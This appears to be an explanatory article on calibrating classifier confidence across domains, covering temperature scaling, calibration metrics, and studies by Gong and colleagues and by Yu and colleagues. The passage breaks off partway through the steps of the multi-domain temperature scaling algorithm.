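# Domain-aware calibration: using several domains to make a model's confidence reliable on domains it has not seen

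## Confidence, calibration and why one temperature does not fit every domain

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung", or a photograph as one of 65 kinds of everyday object. Most classifiers also attach a probability, or confidence, to each answer, and people act on it. A hospital may accept high-confidence readings and send low-confidence ones to a radiologist, which works only if the low-confidence readings are more likely to be wrong. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

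Calibration achieved on one source of data often fails on another. A domain is a data source with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one image style or one set of exam questions. Domain-aware calibration uses labelled data from several known domains to correct a classifier's confidence on a new one. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) motivates the problem with an example in which twenty hospitals run the same model on brain scans, with different patients and machines, and then a twenty-first hospital signs up. Data from the first twenty are kept separate by hospital, in the hope that they show how the correction should vary and that the same pattern holds at the new hospital. The obvious alternative is to pool the data and fit a single correction.

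### From raw scores to a confidence

For each input, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class $\hat y$ is the one with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the confidence $\hat p$. These numbers have the form of probabilities, but the formula does not ensure that they match how often the classifier is right. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every $p$, a prediction made with confidence $p$ is correct with probability $p$.

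To check it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence there. This plot is a reliability diagram. A calibrated classifier lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one lies below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

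$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. A lower ECE is better. Many papers report ECE as a percentage, so 8.66 means an average gap of 0.0866.

### What a temperature does

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. Practitioners choose the $T$ that minimises the log loss on held-out labelled data. The log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the true class. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.67 at $T = 1$. At $T = 2$ the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.51. At $T = 0.5$ they become 4, 2 and 0, and the confidence rises to 0.87. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change.

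Chuan Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in 2017, when they reported that modern neural networks were badly overconfident and that adjusting a single number corrected most of this on data like the training data. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *V-ECE* that newer architectures only partly correct the overconfidence. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse when the data shift. The decline can be large even on easy tasks. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network trained and calibrated on two digit datasets had an ECE of 1.54% on those datasets and 16.2% on a third.

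### Two domains whose errors cancel

Suppose a two-class classifier is used on two domains of equal size and always predicts with confidence 0.8. It is right 90% of the time in domain A and 70% of the time in domain B. If we merge the data, every prediction falls into the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.8 and the accuracy is $(0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8$. The pooled ECE is therefore 0, even though the classifier is underconfident by 0.10 in A and overconfident by 0.10 in B.

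Per-domain ECE catches this. One computes ECE within each of the $K$ domains and then averages:

$$\text{per-domain ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{ECE}(D_k)$$

In the example it is 0.10. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On a set of artificially corrupted photographs, the fit was good when the domains were pooled but much worse on single domains.

A single temperature cannot help here. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Calibration on domain A requires a confidence of 0.9, which means a gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ and $T = 1.39/2.20 \approx 0.63$. Domain B requires a confidence of 0.7, which means a gap of 0.85 and $T \approx 1.64$. Fitting one temperature to the merged data gives $T = 1$, which leaves the confidences unchanged, because average confidence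 already matches average accuracy. More data from the same two domains would still give $T = 1$.

Because the confidence in the example is 0.8 everywhere, it cannot be used to choose the temperature. A domain-aware method must instead use either a label that names the domain or features of the input that differ between A and B.

### What ECE leaves out

ECE is the standard measure in this literature, but it has known defects. Wide bins hide errors within a domain, just as pooling hides errors between domains. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. Narrow bins hold fewer predictions, so their observed accuracy is noisier. If a bin holds ten predictions and each has exactly an 80% chance of being right, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, and ECE counts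 that difference as miscalibration. Berta and colleagues therefore describe the usual estimate as biased upwards. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, also list sensitivity to bins and small test sets as a problem. Some researchers use adaptive ECE, which puts the same number of predictions in each bin. This evens out the noise across bins, but researchers must still choose how many bins to use.

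A deeper problem is that a useless forecast can score perfectly. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) considers a world with two inputs and a predictor that answers 1/2 for both. If one input is always positive, the other is always negative, and both are equally common, the predictor has an ECE of 0 even though it cannot tell them apart. If the two answers change slightly to 0.49 and 0.51, the ECE computed without bins rises to 0.49 when the positive input gets the higher answer, and to 0.51 when it gets the lower one.

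For this reason *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on log loss and the Brier score and treats ECE as a secondary check. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class of example $i$ and 0 for the others. It needs no bins, and lower is better. On yes-or-no tasks many authors score only one of the two probabilities, which halves the result. The expected score splits into two parts. One is the squared calibration error. The other measures how mixed the outcomes remain among inputs that received the same forecast, and it falls only when the forecasts become more informative.

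AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well scores rank cases. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counted as half. In a diagnostic test, the positives are the patients with the disease. In work on confidence, they are usually the correct answers, so AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Random ranking gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

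In the two-domain example, correcting the confidence separately, to 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B, affects each measure differently. Pooled ECE stays at 0, while per-domain ECE falls from 0.10 to 0. The Brier score, in the halved form, falls from 0.16 to 0.15, entirely because of a fall in its second part. AUROC for right against wrong answers rises from 0.50 to 0.66. The confidences now reflect that answers in A deserve more trust than those in B. A single temperature cannot do this for a two-class model, because it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged.

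### What may be known about the test domain

The difficulty of the problem depends on what data we have from the new domain before using the classifier there. In domain generalisation we have none, as with the twenty-first hospital before its first scan. In unsupervised domain adaptation we have inputs but no labels, such as scans without diagnoses. Sometimes we also have a few labels.

Unlabelled inputs help most under covariate shift, the assumption that the inputs change while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. That is, $P_T(x) \neq P_C(x)$ but $P_T(y \mid x) = P_C(y \mid x)$, where $T$ is the test domain and $C$ is the calibration data. One can then weight each calibration example by $w(x) = P_T(x)/P_C(x)$, which is large for inputs that are common in the test domain and rare in the calibration data. The weighted average loss equals the loss on the test domain,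 so the same temperature minimises both. This holds only if the calibration data cover every kind of input in the test domain, so weighting cannot make up for a scanner that is missing from the calibration data.

In practice, the weighting can make calibration worse. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, compared several corrections on Office-Home, a collection of images of 65 object classes in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs). The classifier had already been adapted to the new style with unlabelled images. Averaged over nine transfers from one style to another, its adaptive ECE was 31.34% without calibration and 16.73% with a temperature fitted only on the old style. Two weighting methods that also used the unlabelled images did worse than that temperature, at 24.36% and 22.09%. Penso's explanation is that they still rely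 on the classifier's accuracy on the old style, where it makes fewer mistakes. Penso's own method estimates accuracy on the new style from the unlabelled images, then chooses the temperature that makes confidence match that estimate. It reached 7.93%, against 5.22% for a temperature fitted with the true labels.

Calibrating a model on a new domain is much easier with even a few labels from that domain. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained classifiers of white blood cells on images from one laboratory device and tested them on three datasets from other equipment. ECE on the new data averaged 0.351. A temperature fitted on the original device reduced it to 0.308. Using labelled images from the new equipment reduced it to 0.100 with sixteen images, 0.088 with thirty-two, and 0.074 with all that were available. These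 results suggest that anyone who can label thirty cells from a new scanner has little need for a domain-aware method. Such methods are mainly useful when nobody can label data from the new domain, or when that domain is not known in advance.

### Three baselines under one name

Papers compare their methods with "temperature scaling", but the term covers three things, depending on the data used to fit the temperature. A source-only temperature is fitted on held-out data from the domain or domains on which the classifier was trained. A pooled temperature is fitted on the merged data of all calibration domains. An oracle temperature is fitted on labelled data from the test domain, which nobody has in domain generalisation, so it serves as a target.

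In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared all three temperatures on Office-Home. They trained on one style, calibrated on two others and tested on the fourth, in all twelve possible arrangements. The average ECE was 8.66% with no calibration, 10.45% with the source-only temperature, 6.80% with the pooled temperature and 3.94% with the oracle.

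The source-only temperature was worse than no temperature scaling overall and in nine of the twelve arrangements; in the other three it helped by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Pooling alone covered 56% of the distance from the source-only result to the oracle, without using domain labels. A domain-aware method fitted on several domains will therefore look good against a source-only temperature fitted on one, even if its handling of domains contributes nothing. A fairer baseline is a pooled temperature fitted on the same data as the method. If the method does not beat that baseline, its benefit came from the extra data.

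A pooled temperature can also make calibration worse. Gong and colleagues trained a classifier on product pictures and tested it on photographs. Its ECE was 4.59% without calibration and 10.83% with a temperature pooled from art and clip art. The oracle reached 4.18%, so the classifier needed almost no correction. A domain-aware method could do better here by not using a correction suited to drawings on photographs.

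The baselines are hard to tell apart by their labels in the literature. *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) lists two of them as variants of "TS" and credits both to Guo and colleagues. Its main experiments also train the classifier on all three calibration domains, so the source-only and pooled temperatures are the same number.

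| Baseline | Labelled data used to fit $T$ | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | Held-out data from the training domain or domains | "Source-only" in Gong and colleagues; "Source-TS" in Penso |
| Pooled | Merged data from all calibration domains | "Set-level" in Gong and colleagues; "TS" in Yu and colleagues; "TS with val" in Choi and colleagues |
| Oracle | Data from the test domain | "Target-only" in Gong and colleagues; "Target-TS" in Penso; "TS with test" in Choi and colleagues |

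### A source-only temperature in a second hospital system

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses chest X-rays to show in detail how a temperature fitted only on the source domain goes wrong on a new one. The team trained two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on about 191,000 X-rays from the CheXpert dataset to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), each as a separate yes-or-no question. For each network and finding, they fitted a temperature on CheXpert's 202 validation images and applied it unchanged to MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from another hospital system with about 1,700 to 1,800 usable test images per finding.

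All four temperatures were below 1, which means the networks were underconfident on the validation images. The table gives the results on MIMIC-CXR before and after scaling.

| Network and finding | $T$ | ECE | Brier score | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.049 → 0.050 | 0.833 → 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, pleural effusion | 0.746 | 0.181 → 0.181 | 0.182 → 0.187 | 0.721 → 0.764 |
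| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049 → 0.046 | 0.057 → 0.057 | 0.791 → 0.819 |
| DenseNet-121, pleural effusion | 0.764 | 0.100 → 0.105 | 0.159 → 0.162 | 0.702 → 0.741 |

ECE rose in two settings, fell in one and did not change in the fourth. The uncertainty intervals overlap in every case. Confidence on wrong answers rose in all four settings.

That rise occurs because the temperature is below 1. On a yes-or-no question the network produces one logit $z$, and the probability of "yes" is $1/(1 + e^{-z/T})$. Dividing $z$ by a number below 1 moves it further from zero without changing its sign, so the probability moves towards 0 or 1. At $T = 0.746$, for example, a confidence of 0.70 becomes 0.76. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the network makes the same mistakes with more confidence.

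The rise in confidence on errors in all four settings is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Once the fitted temperature is below 1, confidence on errors has to rise on any dataset, including CheXpert itself. On CheXpert that can be worthwhile, because the correct answers gain confidence too and there are many more of them. Low confidence on errors is also not a goal in itself, since a very large $T$ would achieve it by pushing the confidence of every answer toward 50%. The other columns of the table are more informative. They show no reliable improvement on MIMIC-CXR to offset the networks' greater confidence in their mistakes, and the Brier score got slightly worse in three of the four settings.

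For pneumothorax, ResNet-50's ECE before scaling was 0.080 on CheXpert but only 0.022 on MIMIC-CXR, so the temperature corrected an error that had mostly disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the condition's higher frequency in MIMIC-CXR, 5.9% against 3.5%, offset the network's underconfidence. If so, the shift was not a pure covariate shift, because the same image would be more likely to show pneumothorax in one hospital system than in the other.

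AUROC, which rescaling confidence with these temperatures cannot change, also fell. For pneumothorax, it went from 0.914 to 0.836 with ResNet-50 and from 0.935 to 0.810 with DenseNet-121. The networks therefore also became worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

The team fitted the temperatures on only 202 images, which contain about seven cases of pneumothorax at a frequency of 3.5%, and had already used the same images to choose which version of each network to keep. A larger validation set might have produced different temperatures. The study also covers only one pair of datasets and has no oracle temperature, so it does not measure how much a better choice of $T$ could have helped. A pooled temperature would have required labelled X-rays from at least one more hospital.

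## Clustering several calibration domains: Gong and colleagues, 2021

With labelled data from a single domain, one can fit only a source-only temperature. Gong and colleagues studied how much two or three more labelled domains help when no data from the test domain is available in advance. Their paper, published at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2021, covers the pooled temperature and three refinements that let the temperature vary from image to image.

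Each experiment divides the domains into three separate groups: training domains for the classifier, calibration domains, which provide labelled images for fitting the calibrator, and a target domain used only for testing. Office-Home gives the twelve splits described earlier, each with one training style and two calibration styles. DomainNet is larger, with about 600,000 images in 345 classes. Its six styles are photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics and "Quickdraw" doodles. Each DomainNet split uses two styles for training, three for calibration and one for testing, which gives sixty splits.

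### Four ways to set the temperature

What Gong and colleagues call set-level calibration is the pooled temperature. If $D_1, \dots, D_K$ are the labelled data from the calibration domains and $p_y(x; T)$ is the probability of the true class after dividing the logits by $T$, then

$$T_{\text{pool}} = \arg\min_{T > 0} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_k} -\log p_y(x; T)$$

The cluster-level methods use the classifier's features as well. A neural network computes its logits from a list of numbers in its penultimate layer, and images that look alike to the network have similar lists. The procedure has four steps:

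1. Run the classifier on every calibration image and store its features $f(x)$ and its logits.
2. Merge the images from all calibration domains and divide them into clusters with K-means. This algorithm assigns each image to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the mean of its images, and repeats until the assignments settle. Gong and colleagues used eight or nine clusters.
3. Fit a separate temperature $T_j$ on each cluster $j$, by minimising log loss as usual.
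4. Choose a temperature for a new image from its features.

Step 4 has two versions. The nearest-cluster version finds the cluster mean $\mu_j$ closest to $f(x)$ and uses that cluster's temperature. The regression version fits a function $g$ so that $g(\mu_j)$ is close to $T_j$ for every cluster, then uses $T(x) = g(f(x))$. An image halfway between two clusters can therefore get an intermediate temperature, and an image far from all of them can get a temperature outside the fitted range. (Yu and colleagues later ran a regression on individual samples instead of cluster means.)

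The ensemble averages the rescaled logits from the pooled, nearest-cluster and regression methods. Since all three start from the same logits $z$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{z}{T_a} + \frac{z}{T_b} + \frac{z}{T_c}\right) = \frac{z}{T_{\text{ens}}}, \qquad \frac{1}{T_{\text{ens}}} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{T_a} + \frac{1}{T_b} + \frac{1}{T_c}\right)$$

The ensemble is therefore equivalent to using a single temperature. For members with temperatures of 1, 2 and 4, that temperature is 1.71, compared with an ordinary mean of 2.33, so the ensemble gives more weight to the more confident members.

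Two weaknesses are visible before any experiment. First, k-means groups images only by their features, which the classifier learned in order to separate classes. With 65 kinds of object and eight clusters, a cluster may hold furniture from every style instead of every object from one style, and then its temperature reflects nothing about the domain. Second, the regression has only eight or nine points to learn from. The team used a ResNet, and even a small one produces 512 features per image. Infinitely many linear functions of 512 features pass exactly through nine points, so the choice among them depends on the fitting procedure more than on the data.

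### Why overlap between domains matters

Gong and colleagues justify the extra domains with a bound on how far the loss on the calibration data can be from the loss on the target domain. Fix a temperature, and let $\ell(x)$ be the average log loss at input $x$. Under covariate shift, $\ell$ is the same function on the calibration and target data. The target loss is then the weighted average $L_T = E_C[w(x)\,\ell(x)]$, where $E_C$ is an average over the calibration data and the density ratio $w(x) = P_T(x)/P_C(x)$ is the weight introduced earlier. Subtracting the calibration loss $L_C = E_C[\ell(x)]$ gives

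$$L_T - L_C = E_C\bigl[(w(x) - 1)\,\ell(x)\bigr]$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then yields

$$|L_T - L_C| \le \sqrt{E_C\bigl[(w(x)-1)^2\bigr]}\;\sqrt{E_C\bigl[\ell(x)^2\bigr]}$$

The density ratio averages to 1 over the calibration data, so the first factor is its standard deviation:

$$|L_T - L_C| \le \sqrt{\text{Var}_C(w)}\;\sqrt{E_C\bigl[\ell(x)^2\bigr]}$$

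If the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ at every candidate temperature, the temperature with the lowest loss on the calibration data has a target loss within $2\varepsilon$ of the oracle's.

Suppose half the target images are drawings and half are photographs. If the calibration data have the same mix, $w$ is 1 everywhere and its variance is 0. If only 10% of the calibration images are drawings, $w$ is 5 for drawings and 0.56 for photographs, and the variance is 1.8. If only 1% are drawings, the variance is 24. If none are, $w$ is infinite for drawings, and the bound places no limit on the error.

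Pooling protects against this. Suppose $K$ calibration domains contribute equally and the target domain has the same distribution as one of them. Every target input then appears in the pool at no less than $1/K$ of its target frequency, so $w$ never exceeds $K$ and its variance never exceeds $K - 1$. Calibrating on a single domain gives no such limit if that domain is the wrong one. If it is the right one, however, the variance is 0, and adding an unrelated domain raises it to 1, so the bound does not imply that a larger pool is always better.

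Raw photographs and drawings may have almost no overlap. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, warn that the ratio can grow to infinity where the training data do not cover the test data. They compute it on features that make the domains look alike, which reduces the divergence but does not eliminate it. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) also assumes bounded ratios and acknowledges that this may not hold. Covariate shift is also an assumption, and the chest X-rays discussed earlier probably violate it. The bound applies to log loss, while the experiments report ECE.

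A single temperature fitted to the pooled domains can work well even where the bound gives no guarantee. The temperature only has to suit both the calibration and the target images, and two styles may need the same correction even if they have no image in common. The bound shows why calibration data that matches the target data more closely should help, but not how much three particular styles will help with a fourth.

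### Most of the gain comes from pooling

The table gives average ECE in percent. The ratio beside it is the improvement ratio, which Gong and colleagues use to compare methods across datasets and classifiers. It measures how far a method moves from the source-only result towards the oracle:

$$\text{improvement ratio} = \frac{\text{ECE}_{\text{source-only}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{method}}}{\text{ECE}_{\text{source-only}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{oracle}}}$$

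Here it comes from the averages.

| Method | Office-Home ECE | Ratio | DomainNet ECE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 8.66 | 27% | 16.99 | 0% |
| Source-only temperature | 10.45 | 0% | 16.93 | 0% |
| Pooled temperature | 6.80 | 56% | 7.83 | 61% |
| Nearest cluster | 6.98 | 53% | 6.44 | 70% |
| Cluster regression | 6.94 | 54% | 9.34 | 51% |
| Ensemble | 6.53 | 60% | 6.66 | 69% |
| Oracle temperature | 3.94 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% |

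On Office-Home, using no calibration gives a ratio of 27% because the source-only temperature is such a poor baseline. Neither cluster method improves on the pooled temperature there, but the ensemble gains 0.27 points over it. On DomainNet, the nearest-cluster method gains 1.39 points over pooling, while the regression loses 1.51. Pooling alone achieves 93% of the best method's gain over the source-only temperature on Office-Home and 87% on DomainNet.

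The Office-Home results follow the same pattern on a second measure, "calibration gain", where higher is better and a negative value means calibration got worse. *Supplementary Materials for Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports average gains of 0.45 for the pooled temperature, 0.42 for regression, 0.38 for the nearest cluster, 0.63 for the ensemble and 1.06 for the oracle. The source-only temperature averages −0.60.

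The pooled calibration set contains more domains than the source-only set, and the classifier never trained on them. A classifier makes more mistakes on unfamiliar styles, so its overconfidence on even one such style may resemble its overconfidence on the target domain. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the benefit comes from using several domains and how much comes from using unfamiliar ones.

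Cluster regression does badly on DomainNet because of a few large failures. It is worse than the source-only temperature in 15 of the 60 splits, while the pooled temperature is worse in 10 and the nearest-cluster method in 6. With sketches and photographs as training domains and infographics as the target, ECE is 27.63% with regression, 3.97% with the pooled temperature and 19.36% with no calibration. The nine clusters contain no infographics, so they provide little evidence about what temperature an infographic needs, and a regression can extrapolate to almost any value. The nearest-cluster method has an ECE of 9.72% on the same split, since it can only reuse a temperature that suited a real group of images.

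More recent work has also found that a more flexible calibrator can transfer worse. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tests classifiers on subtypes of a class that were absent from training, such as new kinds of animal under a familiar broad label. A temperature fitted on the familiar subtypes cut ECE on the unfamiliar ones by 18% to 57%, depending on the dataset. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own factor, improved calibration most on the familiar subtypes but transferred worst to the unfamiliar ones. Even with a single temperature, ECE remained higher on unfamiliar subtypes than on familiar ones in every case. On one dataset, it fell from 21.7% to 17.8% on unfamiliar subtypes, compared with 1.4% on familiar ones after scaling.

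### Photographs and doodles are the hard cases

The results depend strongly on the target domain, which the averages don't show. The next table averages the supplement's splits by target and lists each dataset's styles roughly from least to most realistic.

| Target domain | No calibration | Pooled | Nearest cluster | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home: clip art | 14.7 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 4.1 |
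| Office-Home: art | 9.3 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Office-Home: product pictures | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Office-Home: photographs | 4.9 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| DomainNet: Quickdraw | 21.4 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| DomainNet: infographics | 24.0 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| DomainNet: sketches | 16.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| DomainNet: clip art | 11.6 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| DomainNet: paintings | 16.4 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
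| DomainNet: photographs | 11.8 | 13.4 | 9.3 | 2.3 |

The pooled temperature's error is roughly U-shaped, lowest for styles in the middle, which have calibration domains on both sides, and highest at the two ends. On photographs, the pooled temperature is worse than no calibration in both datasets. This pattern would be expected if the right temperature changes steadily with realism, because a pooled temperature is a compromise that fits domains near the middle better than those at the edges.

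The clearest loss on Office-Home is the move from product pictures to photographs, the case mentioned earlier:

| Method | ECE on photographs, classifier trained on product pictures |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 4.59 |
| Source-only temperature | 7.18 |
| Pooled temperature | 10.83 |
| Nearest cluster | 8.72 |
| Cluster regression | 8.05 |
| Ensemble | 7.88 |
| Oracle temperature | 4.18 |

Random variation in the test images does not explain this result. Over repeated random draws, the 95% interval for calibration error is 9.27 to 12.49 with the pooled temperature and 3.38 to 5.86 with no calibration. The likely cause is that art and clip art need a high temperature because the classifier is often wrong about them, whereas the network had already learned from photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, before it saw any product pictures. All the cluster methods do better than the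 pooled temperature here, but each still does worse than the source-only temperature and much worse than no calibration.

On DomainNet, the Quickdraw doodles are the harmful calibration data. The pooled temperature calibrates worse than the source-only one in ten splits, and in all ten the pool contains Quickdraw and lacks photographs. When photographs are the target, the pooled temperature is worse in all six splits with Quickdraw in the calibration pool and better in all four with Quickdraw among the training domains. Training on doodles also changes the classifier, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pool. The largest loss is for a classifier trained on infographics and paintings, whose ECE on photographs is 7.32% with the source-only temperature and 19.77% with the pooled one.

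Clustering helps most in these cases. On that split the nearest-cluster method lowers ECE to 9.15%, presumably because photographs fall near clusters of more realistic images and so are not given the temperature that suits doodles. The ten of sixty DomainNet splits with photographs as the target account for nearly half of the method's total advantage over pooling. In the other fifty, its ECE averages 5.9%, against 6.7% for pooling. Office-Home shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The nearest cluster beats the pooled temperature in only four of twelve splits, including all three in which pooling does worse than no calibration. Clustering therefore mainly protects against a badly matched pool. It cannot supply a temperature that no cluster needed, which limits it at the edges of the temperature range.

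### Training on the extra domains instead

Labelled domains set aside for calibration are unavailable for training, which lowers accuracy in the supplement's Office-Home experiments. Classifiers trained on one style are right on 51.55% of images from new styles. When Gong and colleagues instead trained on three styles and calibrated on held-out images from the same three, accuracy on the fourth rose to 63.35%. ECE was 6.95%, about the same as the 6.80% for the one-style classifiers with a pooled temperature.

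Training on the same labels instead can raise accuracy by twelve points while barely worsening average calibration. This is a serious objection to setting whole domains aside for calibration, at least with so few of them. The effect on calibration depends on the target, though. Classifiers trained on three styles had an ECE of 3.35% on photographs and 2.80% on product pictures, much better than one-style classifiers with the pooled temperature. On clip art, their ECE was 16.01%, compared with 10.0% for the one-style classifiers. A network trained on all the realistic styles remains badly overconfident on the style that looks least like them, and held-out images from its training styles do not reveal the problem.

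Gong and colleagues treat the division of domains between training and calibration as a design choice and say that they explored only one end of the range. A further experiment, on images from the video game StarCraft II, divided the domains more evenly. Ten game maps served as domains, and the task was to recognise six formations of units. Four maps were used to train the classifier, four to calibrate it and two to test it. Calibration reduced ECE from 23.36% to 6.30%, close to the oracle's 5.17%. With a training method that encourages features common to all maps, ECE was 11.63% before calibration and 4.41% after, against 2.96% for the oracle. Combining this training method with calibration therefore gave a lower error than either alone. Maps from one game probably differ less than doodles and photographs do, which would make calibration on four maps more likely to work on a new one. The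 published comparison does not include a pooled or source-only temperature, so it is unclear how much a more elaborate calibrator contributed.

In a later benchmark, Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, large networks with broad earlier training, were much better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, whichever calibrator they used. In a further test, they traced the improvement to the earlier training rather than to model size. Calibrating the models afterwards still helped significantly. The absolute errors in the 2021 experiments may therefore be larger than those of a current classifier, but the choice of calibrator still matters.

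### The comparison with TransCal and weighted temperature scaling

Gong and colleagues report in their abstract that their ECE on Office-Home is 8.86 points lower than that of leading methods for domain adaptation, or 35 points more in improvement ratio. Those methods, TransCal and weighted temperature scaling, need unlabelled images from the target domain. Gong's methods don't need these images, but they use labels from two extra domains.

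Both competing methods fit one temperature on labelled source images, weighting each image by an estimate of the density ratio $w(x)$. They get this estimate by training a second classifier to tell source images from target images by their features. If the classifier gives an image probability $q$ of coming from the target domain, and the two sets are equally large, the weight is $q/(1-q)$. Weighted temperature scaling (Pampari and Ermon) then minimises the weighted log loss, while TransCal, introduced in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020), minimises a weighted ECE. TransCal also raises every weight to a learned power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the extreme ones, and adds correction terms that reduce random error in the estimated ECE.

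Weighting improves calibration when the weights are accurate. Pampari and Ermon tested this on two-class image sets whose class mix they had changed themselves, so they knew the correct weights. In one set, weighting reduced the ECE of temperature scaling from 0.124 to 0.030, close to the oracle's 0.027. When they added enough noise to the weights, the result was worse than no calibration. On Office-Home, where they had to estimate the weights, the average ECE over twelve transfers was 10.3% without calibration, 9.6% with a source-only temperature, 9.8% with the weighted one and 3.6% with the oracle.

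Gong and colleagues copied the ECE figures for both methods from the two earlier papers instead of running the methods on their own classifiers. The ensemble's 6.53% is far below TransCal's average of 16.2% but only 3.2 points below the 9.8% average for weighted temperature scaling, so a margin of 8.86 points can only refer to TransCal.

That margin mostly reflects different starting points. Wang and colleagues calibrated networks that had already been adapted to the target images with CDAN, a method that trains the features to look alike across domains. Before calibration, those networks had an average ECE of 27.9%, against 8.66% for Gong's classifiers. Even uncalibrated, Gong's classifiers had an ECE 7.5 points lower than TransCal's calibrated networks. The improvement ratio is meant to correct for this, but it depends on the baseline chosen. Replacing the source-only ECE in the formula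 with the uncalibrated ECE reverses the order, with TransCal covering about 54% of the distance to the oracle and Gong's ensemble 45%.

There is also an error somewhere in the copied figures, because two tables by Wang and colleagues give different ECEs for TransCal on the three transfers from photographs. One table gives 21.6% on art, 4.5% on clip art and 15.6% on product pictures. The other gives 9.1%, 21.6% and 4.5%, as though the values had shifted by one column. Gong's supplement uses the first set. Using the second would lower TransCal's average to 15.6%, a small change compared with the difference in base models.

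Comparing only results that used the same adaptation method would not have been enough, because uncalibrated ECE varies between papers even then. Pampari and Ermon also used CDAN with a ResNet-50 network on Office-Home, and their uncalibrated ECE was 10.3%, little more than a third of Wang's. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *PseudoCal*, trained the same combination again and got 14.62%. The solution is to run every calibrator on the same classifiers, as a later re-test on four image datasets does for the clustering methods. Hu and colleagues did this for TransCal with six adaptation methods on Office-Home. TransCal did better than the source-only temperature with three of them and worse with the other three. With SAFN, TransCal had an ECE of 4.57% against 7.94% for the source-only temperature, and with ATDOC it had 14.73% against 7.68%.

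## Predicting a temperature from features: multi-domain temperature scaling, 2022

Gong and colleagues fitted their regression to only eight or nine cluster means, and formed the clusters without regard to each image's domain. Yu and colleagues' method, multi-domain temperature scaling (MD-TS), instead fits one temperature per domain, then uses every calibration image to fit a regression that predicts a temperature from the network's features. Their main baseline is a pooled temperature fitted on the same images and applied to the same networks, so extra data cannot explain a difference between the two.

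*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* also uses the name "multi-domain temperature scaling", but for a single temperature pooled over all domains except the target, with no regression on features.

### The algorithm

Let $D_k$ be the labelled held-out data from calibration domain $k$, and let $\Psi(x)$ be the network's features for input $x$. MD-TS has four steps:

1. For each calibration domain $k$, fit an ordinary temperature $\hat T_k$ on $D_k$.
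2. Compute the features of every calibration image and attach to each image the temperature of its domain. All images from one hospital get the same number.
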